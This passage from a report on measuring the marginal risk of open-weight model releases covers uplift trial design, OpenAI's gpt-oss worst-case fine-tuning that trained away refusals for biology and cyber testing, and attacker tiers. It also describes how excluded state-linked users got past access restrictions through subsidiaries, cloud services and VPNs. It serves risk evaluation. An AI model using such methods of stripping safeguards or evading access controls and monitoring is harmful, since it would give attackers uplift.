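| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |

Researchers who want to claim that uplift is negligible need more than a trial that found no difference. They should state in advance the smallest increase that would matter, then show that the top of the confidence interval falls below it. The laboratory trial does not meet that standard. On its main outcome, the interval for the ratio between the arms runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a true success rate of about 17% among people with models. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to answer its main question, but a developer who cites only the success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% would omit that.

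Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Requiring both protects a developer against false alarms, but a developer can pass a small trial simply because the trial could not detect much. OpenAI raised this problem in its 2024 study, noting that ordinary statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a test for dangerous capabilities a missed effect can do far more harm than a false alarm.

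Researchers can increase a trial's statistical power without recruiting thousands of people. They can score how far each person gets instead of only counting those who finish. In the laboratory trial, looking at the 22 steps revealed a pattern that the main outcome did not show. Researchers can also test only for an improvement and ignore the possibility that the model makes people worse, which reduces the required sample size from 1,470 to about 1,160.

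### Keeping the internet-only arm honest

Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so a participant who uses only Google may still get help from a language model. Some participants are also used to language models before the trial starts. About half of the students in OpenAI's 2024 trial used them every day outside it.

If researchers don't account for AI use in the internet-only arm, the measured uplift shrinks as that use grows, even though the model is as helpful as ever. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 7.5% succeed with it, and a fifth of the internet-only arm uses an equally good model without the researchers knowing. That arm's success rate rises to 5.5%, and the trial needs about 2,380 people per arm instead of 1,470 to have the same chance of detecting a difference. Two teams working a few years apart could both report an "internet-only" baseline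 and mean quite different things by it.

Blocking AI completely makes the search arm stable, but the arm then represents people who have search and no AI, and there are fewer and fewer of them. SaferAI uses the same reference point in its risk models, which start from attackers who make little or no use of AI (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). This reference point is better suited to estimating AI's total effect than to deciding about one release. Participants who rely on chatbots in daily life may also do worse without them than people who never had them.

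Researchers should therefore decide which of these people the arm represents, and then make sure that it does:

- Name the tools. "Internet access" is too vague. The trial plan should list the search engine, whether its AI answers are on, which chatbots are allowed and on what dates. The model arm needs the same care: in the laboratory trial, participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.
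- Enforce the rules with equipment. Hong and colleagues handed out laptops and phones and blocked AI websites and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network. They also blocked messaging, allowed participants to read forums but not post, and banned study outside the sessions. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone who used AI, and proctors watched the biologists' screens.
- Look for leaks and report them. In the exit survey of the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted occasional AI use. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Self-reports probably miss some cases, so researchers should check them against device logs.
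- Analyse everyone in the arm they were assigned to, then repeat the analysis without the rule-breakers. Dropping them from the start could undo the balance that random assignment created.
- Give both arms the same AI training before assigning them, as Hong and colleagues did, and record how much each person already uses AI.

### When to add an existing open model

To measure what a release adds for people who already use open models, a trial needs a third arm with access to the internet and the strongest existing open model. Participants who get the new model should have the existing one too.

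The internet-only arm is still necessary. Without it, the researchers in the previous section's invented example could measure the 3 points that the new model adds to existing open models, but not the 9 points that all the open models together add to search. Detecting the 9-point gap takes about 150 people per arm, while detecting the 3-point gap takes about 1,770, so a trial that is big enough for the comparison with search can be far too small for the comparison with existing models.

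A trial needs only two arms, internet search and the new model, when no existing open model is useful for the task. Two arms are also usually enough when a large trial has ruled out any meaningful uplift over search, unless the new model and an existing one might help more together than either does alone. A third arm, with an existing open model, is necessary when earlier tests suggest that such a model already helps, or when the developer plans to argue that the release adds little because similar models are available. A developer who relies on that argument should fund the third arm.

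In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI compared Beam, its first open-weight model, with Kimi K3 in a trial of 20 people. It found no significant difference and concluded that neither model offers material uplift. A trial this small can miss a large difference. With two groups of ten and a pass-or-fail task, if nobody in one group succeeds, at least five people in the other must succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Even strong evidence that the two models perform equally would not show that either is harmless, since both could help people much more than internet search does.

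Every extra arm adds hundreds or thousands of participants to a trial, so researchers will have to test most combinations of tools automatically and save trials with people for the few comparisons that could change a decision.

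## Existing open and closed models as the comparison: the gpt-oss assessment

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then compared it with other companies' open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues, describes this work and was published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. It is the most explicit published use of a current baseline, because it names each comparison model and describes how the researchers tested it.

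Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They also gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, because a company can do very little about a model once its weights are public. Their marginal-risk assessment compared capabilities and was separate from the clause in OpenAI's safety policy that lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to competitors.

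### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can train gpt-oss further but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

The gap between those two abilities is narrower than it sounds. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Failed experiments, staff and data would push the real cost up, so this attacker probably lacks expertise more than chips. The assumption that the attacker could not build an equivalent model matters because someone who could would gain much less from the release.

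OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns a novice whom the model gives meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A test that assumes a skilled attacker is relevant to this threshold if the attacker prepares the model and a novice then uses it. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their results help to estimate an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

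METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed OpenAI's methods, described a case outside this threat model. A biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker could heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then use without paying for the training.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains its own model further before release to estimate the most a hostile user could get from it. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. Its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b until it almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks and another on cybersecurity tasks, and released neither. They left out AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and they doubted that a little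 more training would change that.

OpenAI used the same training system as for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the worst case in other ways. Their specialist datasets were small and had gaps, and their scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and memory) were simple. They did not put back the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

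The researchers tested indirectly whether filtering biology-related data out of gpt-oss's training mattered. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini had seen about twice as much of this data as gpt-oss and performed about as well on general tests. After similar training to stop it refusing, o4-mini did no better at biology, relative to gpt-oss, than its general ability would predict. The researchers took this as a sign that attackers might not gain much quickly by adding the missing data, though the researchers did not try adding it themselves.

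### The comparison models

| Comparison model | How OpenAI tested it | Likely effect on the margin measured for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (open-weight) | No extra training, and no web browsing in OpenAI's own tests | Too large, because attackers can improve these models too |
| Perplexity Deep Research | The commercial product, as a stand-in for a DeepSeek model with browsing | Unclear, because outsiders can't see exactly what the product contains |
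| o3, in biology | A helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests | Too small, because real customers face refusals, monitoring and bans |
| o3, in cybersecurity | The ordinary version, which refused 0.7% of the time | Too small, because the test left out monitoring and bans |

OpenAI included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool, to estimate how much browsing would add to an open-weight model, citing public remarks from early 2025 that implied the tool ran on DeepSeek R1. Those remarks predate R1-0528, the version OpenAI tested directly. A stand-in like this is better than nothing, but an assessor can measure the effect of browsing much more cleanly by giving the open-weight model a browser.

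### Biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. The table shows the level of expert performance used as a baseline, and how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did against o3 and the three other open-weight models.

| Test | What it covers | Expert level | Against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
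| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published lab procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Significantly better |

The fine-tuned model passed the expert level only on Gryphon Free Response, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. Most of the improvement in biology came from giving the model a web browser and training it not to refuse. Letting several copies vote on an answer did not help.

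The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much, and in the OpenAI model card, which covers the final release version, o3 comes first on that test too. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so each is worth nearly 2 points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance what was already possible.

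SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also did more open-ended testing and judged that, overall, gpt-oss remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, which involve exploiting a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and kept a separate professional-level set for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. On the professional set, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Training seemed to improve its score slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error.

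The methods that had helped in biology did not help here. The original gpt-oss never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early. Other attempts to draw out more performance added at most four points.

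The researchers also estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again. If attempts were independent and each had probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, however, so they fitted a curve in which later attempts add less:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When it is below 1, extra attempts help less than independent ones would. With an invented p of 10%, an attacker reaches a 75% chance of success after 14 attempts if α is 1, but needs 174 if α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. An attacker searching published code for flaws might manage that many, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed in a live network.

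The hardest tests used five simulated computer networks. Every model scored 0% on them without help, and OpenAI's two documents differ on whether any model succeeded with hints. When every model scores zero, the margin is zero whichever model is the baseline, so these results are evidence about absolute capability but not about what gpt-oss adds.

The cybersecurity evaluation also had no open-weight comparison. The researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, reasoning that even the most capable released models were well below the High threshold. That is a reasonable argument about absolute risk in August 2025, but the assessment did not measure what gpt-oss added for an attacker already running DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.

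### Equal elicitation and equal tools

In OpenAI's biology comparison, the attacker with gpt-oss spends heavily on improving it, while the attacker without gpt-oss uses DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 exactly as downloaded. An attacker able to improve gpt-oss could also improve those models.

Elicitation is the effort an assessor puts into drawing out a model's best performance. Write s for a model's score as released and g for the points that full elicitation adds. With M as the new model and O as the existing open one, a fair head-to-head comparison is

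(s_M + g_M) − (s_O + g_O)

and OpenAI's main comparison was

(s_M + g_M) − s_O

which is too large by g_O, the improvement that nobody made to the rival. Suppose M scores 25 as released and 40 after full elicitation, while O scores 30 as released. OpenAI's method would put M 10 points ahead. If O also gains 15 points from the same treatment, M is really 5 points behind, and if O gains only 4, M is 6 points ahead.

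Comparing both models as released gives s_M − s_O, which is right only if modification would improve both equally. Wallace and colleagues also make this comparison, using the released gpt-oss without browsing and the unmodified rivals. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The researchers acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for the rival models, and say they could not afford to fine-tune all of them. They argue that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still outperformed it must be more capable. This is a good argument for a developer claiming a small margin, because the bias makes the margin look larger. It applies to the tests on which the rivals kept up.

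The rival models did not keep up on TroubleshootingBench, so the argument doesn't apply there. The original gpt-oss also beat them on this benchmark, so the fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, but unequal tools may be part of it. Underestimating the rivals also makes the existing risk look lower than it was, which matters to anyone judging absolute risk.

An assessor can easily give every model the same browser, scaffold, number of attempts and help in getting past refusals. Fine-tuning every model equally takes much more work, so the assessor can start with the strongest open-weight rival. If fine-tuning improves that rival about as much as the new model, comparing the others as released is probably fair. If it improves the rival much more or much less, the comparison depends on elicitation, and the assessor should test more rivals this way.

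Test scores don't capture everything that affects marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues treated them as the only factor, but noted that models also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 GB of memory. A much bigger model like Kimi K2 can match gpt-oss's score and still be too large for many of the people who could use gpt-oss.

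### Closed models with and without safeguards

OpenAI used the helpful-only o3 for two purposes, but it suits only one, which is showing that a model is below the company's High threshold. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold, so a model that performs worse should be too. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so testing o3 without refusals is correct for this purpose.

The researchers also used o3 to represent what attackers could already get from closed models. They chose the helpful-only version as an upper bound on what jailbreaks and similar workarounds could extract. An upper bound on the baseline gives only a lower bound on the marginal risk, so a small difference from this baseline can't show that the marginal risk is small.

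The margin measured on Gryphon Free Response depends heavily on whether the comparison model refuses. OpenAI's released models score about 0% because they always refuse, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored above the expert level of about 20%. Its margin is therefore more than 20 points over a closed model that refuses everything, but negative compared with the helpful-only o3. A real attacker's situation is between these two cases, because they can get some answers out of a closed model but risk losing their account.

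Once the researchers had worked around the models' refusals, all three of the existing open-weight models tested scored about as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. An attacker who already had those models would therefore gain little from gpt-oss on this test, however one counts o3. How one counts closed models becomes decisive when no existing open-weight model performs as well as the new one, which is also when a release is most worrying.

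One outside reviewer recommended scoring closed models with refusals counted as zero, to see how far an open-weight model could fill the gaps. OpenAI declined, saying that its closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, with the exception of Gryphon's, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. The explanation is fair, but it also means that most of these tests can't detect the main advantage an attacker gets from open weights, which is freedom from refusals and bans, because harmless stand-in tasks don't trigger refusals and no test of this kind triggers a ban.

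Assessors should therefore score each closed model both with and without its safeguards, on tasks that include some the safeguards block. If the margin is small against both versions, the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion. If it is small only against the version without safeguards, the developer is assuming that attackers have a model OpenAI does not sell them.

The choice of o3 also biased the comparison in the other direction. OpenAI had released a stronger closed model, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025 and was already treating it as High in biology. The OpenAI model card mentions a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. Using that version would have raised the baseline and made gpt-oss's margin look smaller. The comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss was below a model that was itself below the High threshold, but readers can't tell how far it was from a model that OpenAI treated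 as above it.

### The cut-off date

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the assessment. According to the OpenAI model card, these two models had progressed far enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology.

SecureBio had already finished its analysis by then, so it ran neither model on its four tests. SecureBio's results put gpt-oss a few points ahead of the best open-weight model it tested, while the evidence that newer rivals had caught up comes from OpenAI's own follow-up tests. Both findings can be true, but the second mattered more for the release and has not been independently checked.

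OpenAI was right to add the new models, since attackers could use them on release day. But a developer who can update the comparison list at any time can wait until a competitor releases a strong model, then report a smaller marginal risk for its own unchanged model. Developers also can't test against a list that changes every week.

A developer can fix the comparison list on a stated date before testing starts and report the margin against that list in full. It can then test models released later with the same tools and report them in an addendum next to the original result, so readers can see how much of the change in the margin comes from other companies' releases. Models that rivals have announced but not released should stay off the list, because attackers can't use them yet.

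### The outside reviews

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on finding mistakes in lab procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and created TroubleshootingBench.

METR made 17 of the recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of its six urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check which expert scores a model would have to beat.

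According to METR, o3, the model gpt-oss is compared with, was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it does not fully represent real laboratory troubleshooting, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. Without it, o3 would have beaten the expert level on all three remaining tests. o3 later fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench too, which supports OpenAI's judgement, though only OpenAI can see the threshold that gpt-oss stayed under.

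Developers can also choose which expert score to compare a model against. On Tacit Knowledge, every model in the OpenAI model card beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A developer could truthfully report either that its model outperforms most experts or that it falls short of the expert consensus.

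METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. Its recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The researchers reworded the end of the abstract for the ICLR version. The original said that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", while the ICLR version says that they led the researchers to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The new wording is a claim about harm in the world, but the evidence for it is test scores, mostly on harmless stand-in tasks. The researchers were more careful in the body of the original paper, where they called the results noisy and said they were not making a final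 determination of the risk.

### The comparison models since 2025

Other companies have better models than any on OpenAI's list. The paper's web page now links to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra among OpenAI's latest models. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 has succeeded Kimi K2, and Reflection AI compared Beam with K3.

The cybersecurity argument is now the most outdated. In August 2025 OpenAI could skip the open-weight comparison because no released model was close to the High threshold. Since AISI saw jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, a developer who releases a strong open-weight model has to measure its marginal cyber risk. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They also advised developers to consider absolute risk, to guard against risk creep.

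Attackers can already use gpt-oss, so it belongs in the baseline for later releases. Its weights have not changed since August 2025, but fine-tuning methods and scaffolds have improved. Assessors should test it again with current methods, because OpenAI's 2025 scores probably understate what an attacker can do with it now.

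## Setting the baseline for different attackers

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss by imagining one attacker, a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget. Once the weights were public, a teenager with a gaming PC, a criminal gang and an intelligence service could all download them. These attackers already had different tools, so the release added a different amount to what each could do.

### Four tiers of attacker

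Tse and colleagues, who work for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, sort the people who might misuse a frontier open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model unmodified and rely on bypass methods that others have published. Skilled developers have a single server and use public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can fully retrain the model and build the software that lets it act as an agent. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

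These tiers describe what people can do with open weights. An assessor also has to work out which closed models people in each tier can use, and the last column below gives a reasonable guess.

| Tier | Open-weight models within reach | Closed models within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Small models on a home computer, larger ones through a hosting company | An ordinary account, with safeguards mostly working |
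| Skilled developers | Models the size of gpt-oss-120b on one server, with some modification | API access, with more skill at finding gaps in the safeguards |
| Professional teams | The largest models on rented hardware, fully retrained | Many accounts, perhaps through front companies |
| Well-resourced actors | Everything, on their own hardware | The same, and possibly stolen weights or an equivalent model of their own |

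Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect these models to add risk mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai publishes large open-weight models and benefits from the idea that amateurs can't do much with them. But an ordinary user can get around the hardware requirement by renting access to a large model from a hosting company, or by running a smaller copy that someone more skilled has already modified.

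The tiers also leave out an attacker's location and willingness to have their activity recorded, both of which matter a great deal for the baseline. Two laboratories with identical servers are in the same tier even if one is in a country that the leading AI companies refuse to serve. Some attackers will not use a service that keeps records, however good it is.

### Countries and companies that OpenAI and Anthropic exclude

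OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where customers may use its services and warns that OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. The list omits China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. It includes Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, so it is a poor guide to where dangerous groups operate. The document also has no rule about who owns a customer.

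Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The Decoder named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries the rule targets. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore ineligible for Claude, though OpenAI's list alone would not exclude it.

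In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie. An updated policy took effect on 12 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* collected users' reports of how the company was applying it. Some users kept access after a check involving a Chinese passport. Another user passed a review on 31 October but lost their account after a second review on 12 November. The policy concerns residence and ownership, not nationality, which may explain some of the differences.

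Governments can also change who has access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. For a while, a baseline that included them would have been wrong for every attacker outside Anthropic, including Americans.

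### Excluded users who got access anyway

Closed models may still belong in the baseline for attackers in excluded countries, because users can get around these rules. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule because companies from restricted regions kept gaining access, for example through foreign subsidiaries. But in July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Ant Financial and ByteDance were still using Claude. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, their alleged routes included overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, and VPNs, which hide a user's location. These are large businesses that want a good coding tool, not attackers, but a state agency could use the same routes.

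State-linked groups have also gained access to Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, three accounts aligned with a Chinese municipal security service used Claude for surveillance and for repression of people abroad. An actor linked to Iran used it to recommend targets among US naval forces. Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. It suspected that the scientists in each case had ties to a government or military in a restricted country, or had deliberately hidden their location and identity, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*.

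OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for covert propaganda. In October OpenAI banned accounts traced to Russia and Iran. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that the Iranian operation had placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen news outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. If the operation used ChatGPT throughout, it had more than a year of access from a country OpenAI does not serve.

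Outsiders can't easily check these attributions, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But access matters more than intent for setting a baseline, and the reports are good evidence that people the companies meant to exclude were able to use closed models for some time.

The access was limited, however. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* noted that none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic's systems blocked one scientist's request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus more transmissible. In another case, Anthropic steered a bird flu researcher towards weaker models. A realistic baseline for a state-linked group therefore includes closed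 models, perhaps a generation behind the best, with their safeguards on and a risk of losing the account.

Safeguards also affect the tiers differently. According to Business Today, Anthropic designed the protections on its older models, such as Claude Opus 4, mainly to stop novices recreating known biological weapons. Those protections restricted experts less than novices. Anthropic now restricts a much wider range of biology questions on its newest models, so experts get less help from them than they would have under the old rules. Other things being equal, the same open-weight release would therefore add more for experts today.

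### Actors with a good model of their own

An excluded actor gains little from a new release if it already has an equally good domestic model. In the last row of the invented example, for instance, people have a closed model without safeguards, so M adds nothing.

A Chinese state agency that can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own servers would probably gain little from a weaker American open-weight model, but it might gain a lot from one that matched the best closed models, which K3 does not. According to CBS News, Moonshot acknowledges that K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims that it beats some of them in certain categories, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and performance on software projects is an imperfect guide to usefulness in attacks.

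Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models, so attackers in other countries can use them. For a sanctioned country without a leading developer of its own, how much the next open-weight release adds depends on how good these models already are. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If it went ahead, foreign attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get newer versions, in which case a strong release from elsewhere would add more for them.

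China's domestic models may not be fully independent of foreign ones. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's outputs. If the accusation is right, stricter enforcement of access restrictions could slow the development of domestic alternatives as well as cut off direct access to foreign models.

An assessor should therefore set different baselines for sanctioned groups, depending on the tools each can already use. In the invented example, a group that has only search and open models gains 3 points from M, a group that can also get around the exclusion gains 4, and a group with an equivalent of the unsafeguarded closed model gains nothing.

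### Attackers who do not want to be watched

Suppose that a closed model and an open-weight one are equally capable, and that either would give an attacker a 20% chance of success over a ten-week project. Each week, the closed model's provider has a 10% chance of noticing the attacker and cutting them off for good. The attacker lasts all ten weeks with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the chance of success on the closed service is about 7%. On the attacker's own hardware it is still 20%. The open-weight model is worth 13 more points to this attacker, although a test of capability alone would show no difference.

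The gap shrinks if the attacker can open a new account after each ban, and grows if the provider reports people to the police. An attacker who fears arrest may never open an account, in which case the closed model does not belong in their baseline.

Some users avoid closed tools because they might be watched. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reported in July 2026 that Alibaba had banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that hidden code in it could flag users based in China or linked to a Chinese lab. An Anthropic employee called the code an experiment from March, meant to stop people from abusing accounts or copying Claude through its outputs, and said stronger safeguards had replaced it. Alibaba is a competitor protecting its business, and an intelligence service would have more reason than Alibaba to worry about being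 watched.

The scientists in Anthropic's report disguised the purpose of their research and, in at least some cases, their location, so they clearly wanted to avoid detection. They still used a monitored service. They may have found Claude better than any open model they could run, or just easier to use. An assessor therefore can't assume that every state-linked actor refuses to use closed models.

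Attackers who rent hardware to run an open-weight model give up some of this privacy. Only people who own enough hardware keep all of it. Almost anyone owns enough to run small models, but only well-resourced actors own enough to run the largest.

### When one model can replace another

The claim that a release adds little risk because attackers could use something similar depends on the three conditions that Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out for equally capable models. How well each holds varies by attacker tier.

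Williams and colleagues point out that information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, so attackers may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. Ordinary users are the most likely to do this. A professional team can test several models to find out which is more dangerous.

Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively expensive because of the hardware and set-up. Ordinary users have the most trouble with this, while a professional team that already runs one large open-weight model can replace it with another fairly easily.

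**No complementarity.** This condition is the least likely to hold, because models with different strengths can achieve more together than either can alone.

The argument that a new model adds little risk because a substitute already exists can fail for different reasons, depending on the attacker's skill. Ordinary users might not find the substitute or manage to run it. Skilled groups can do both, but they are also best placed to combine it with the new model. The argument is strongest for a state agency whose own model is better than the new release at everything the agency needs.

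An opinion article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. That is plausible for the governments, universities and start-ups the article is concerned with, which have legitimate reasons to look for the next best model and staff to install it. It is less convincing for attackers, who may not look as carefully. The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models.

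### Averaging across attackers

To get one number for a release, an assessor can estimate what it adds for each group of attackers and take a weighted average. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of attackers and the release adds mᵢ points for that group, then

average margin = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

In the invented example, 20% of attackers have only search, 50% also use existing open models, and 30% also use a safeguarded closed model. M raises these groups' success rates by 9, 3 and 4 percentage points, so the average increase is 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.5 points. The overall success rate rises from 9.4% to 13.9%.

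Different shares give different averages:

| Search only | Search and open models | Search, open models and a safeguarded closed model | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.7 points |
| 5% | 65% | 30% | 3.6 points |
| 5% | 25% | 70% | 4.0 points |

The average depends mostly on how many attackers have only search. Moving 10% of attackers from the open-model group to the search-only group raises it by 0.6 points, while moving them to the closed-model group raises it by only 0.1. If that 10% instead had a domestic model as good as the unsafeguarded closed one, M would add nothing for them and the average would fall from 4.5 to 4.2.

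These figures assume that everyone who could use M does. The search-only group did not use the free open models already available, so some of its members will probably ignore M too. If only half the group uses M, the group's average gain falls from 9 points to 4.5 and the overall average from 4.5 to 3.6.

The example also assumes that all attackers have similar skills, because the invented trial recruited similar people for every group. A real assessment would need success rates for each tier of attacker, because an expert team might gain more or less than novices from the same tools.

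Weighting each group by its size treats every success as equally harmful, which is wrong if some groups aim at much bigger targets. Suppose a success by someone in the closed-model group does ten times as much harm as a success by anyone else. That group's share of the average margin rises from 27% when every success counts the same (1.2 of 4.5 points) to 78% when successes are weighted by harm (12 of 15.3 units). An assessor who is worried about catastrophic attacks should therefore spend more time on the few groups capable of them than their size alone would justify. Groups that attack more often should also count for more.

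### Evidence that could set the weights

Nobody has published reliable estimates of what share of attackers use each kind of tool. Company threat reports are the most detailed source, but Anthropic said the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". Such reports can show that some attackers use a tool, but not what share do. They also cover only people the companies caught on their own services. An attacker who ran an open-weight model at home would not appear, so the reports would make closed models look more popular among attackers than they are.

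Providers could improve this evidence by publishing, without naming anyone, how many accounts they closed for each kind of misuse, how long those accounts had been active, and which models they had used. The time before a ban would also help to estimate the weekly chance of detection in the secrecy example, although the data would omit accounts that providers never catch. Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or account closures by 12 November, and OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in its October cases.

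For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, including abuse on comparable closed services, monitoring of modified copies on public sites, and shared incident reports. These signals can reveal kinds of misuse that the developer can't observe, but they are weak evidence of how common each is. For example, CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. That shows a large supply, but not how many people use the models or how many of those users intend harm.

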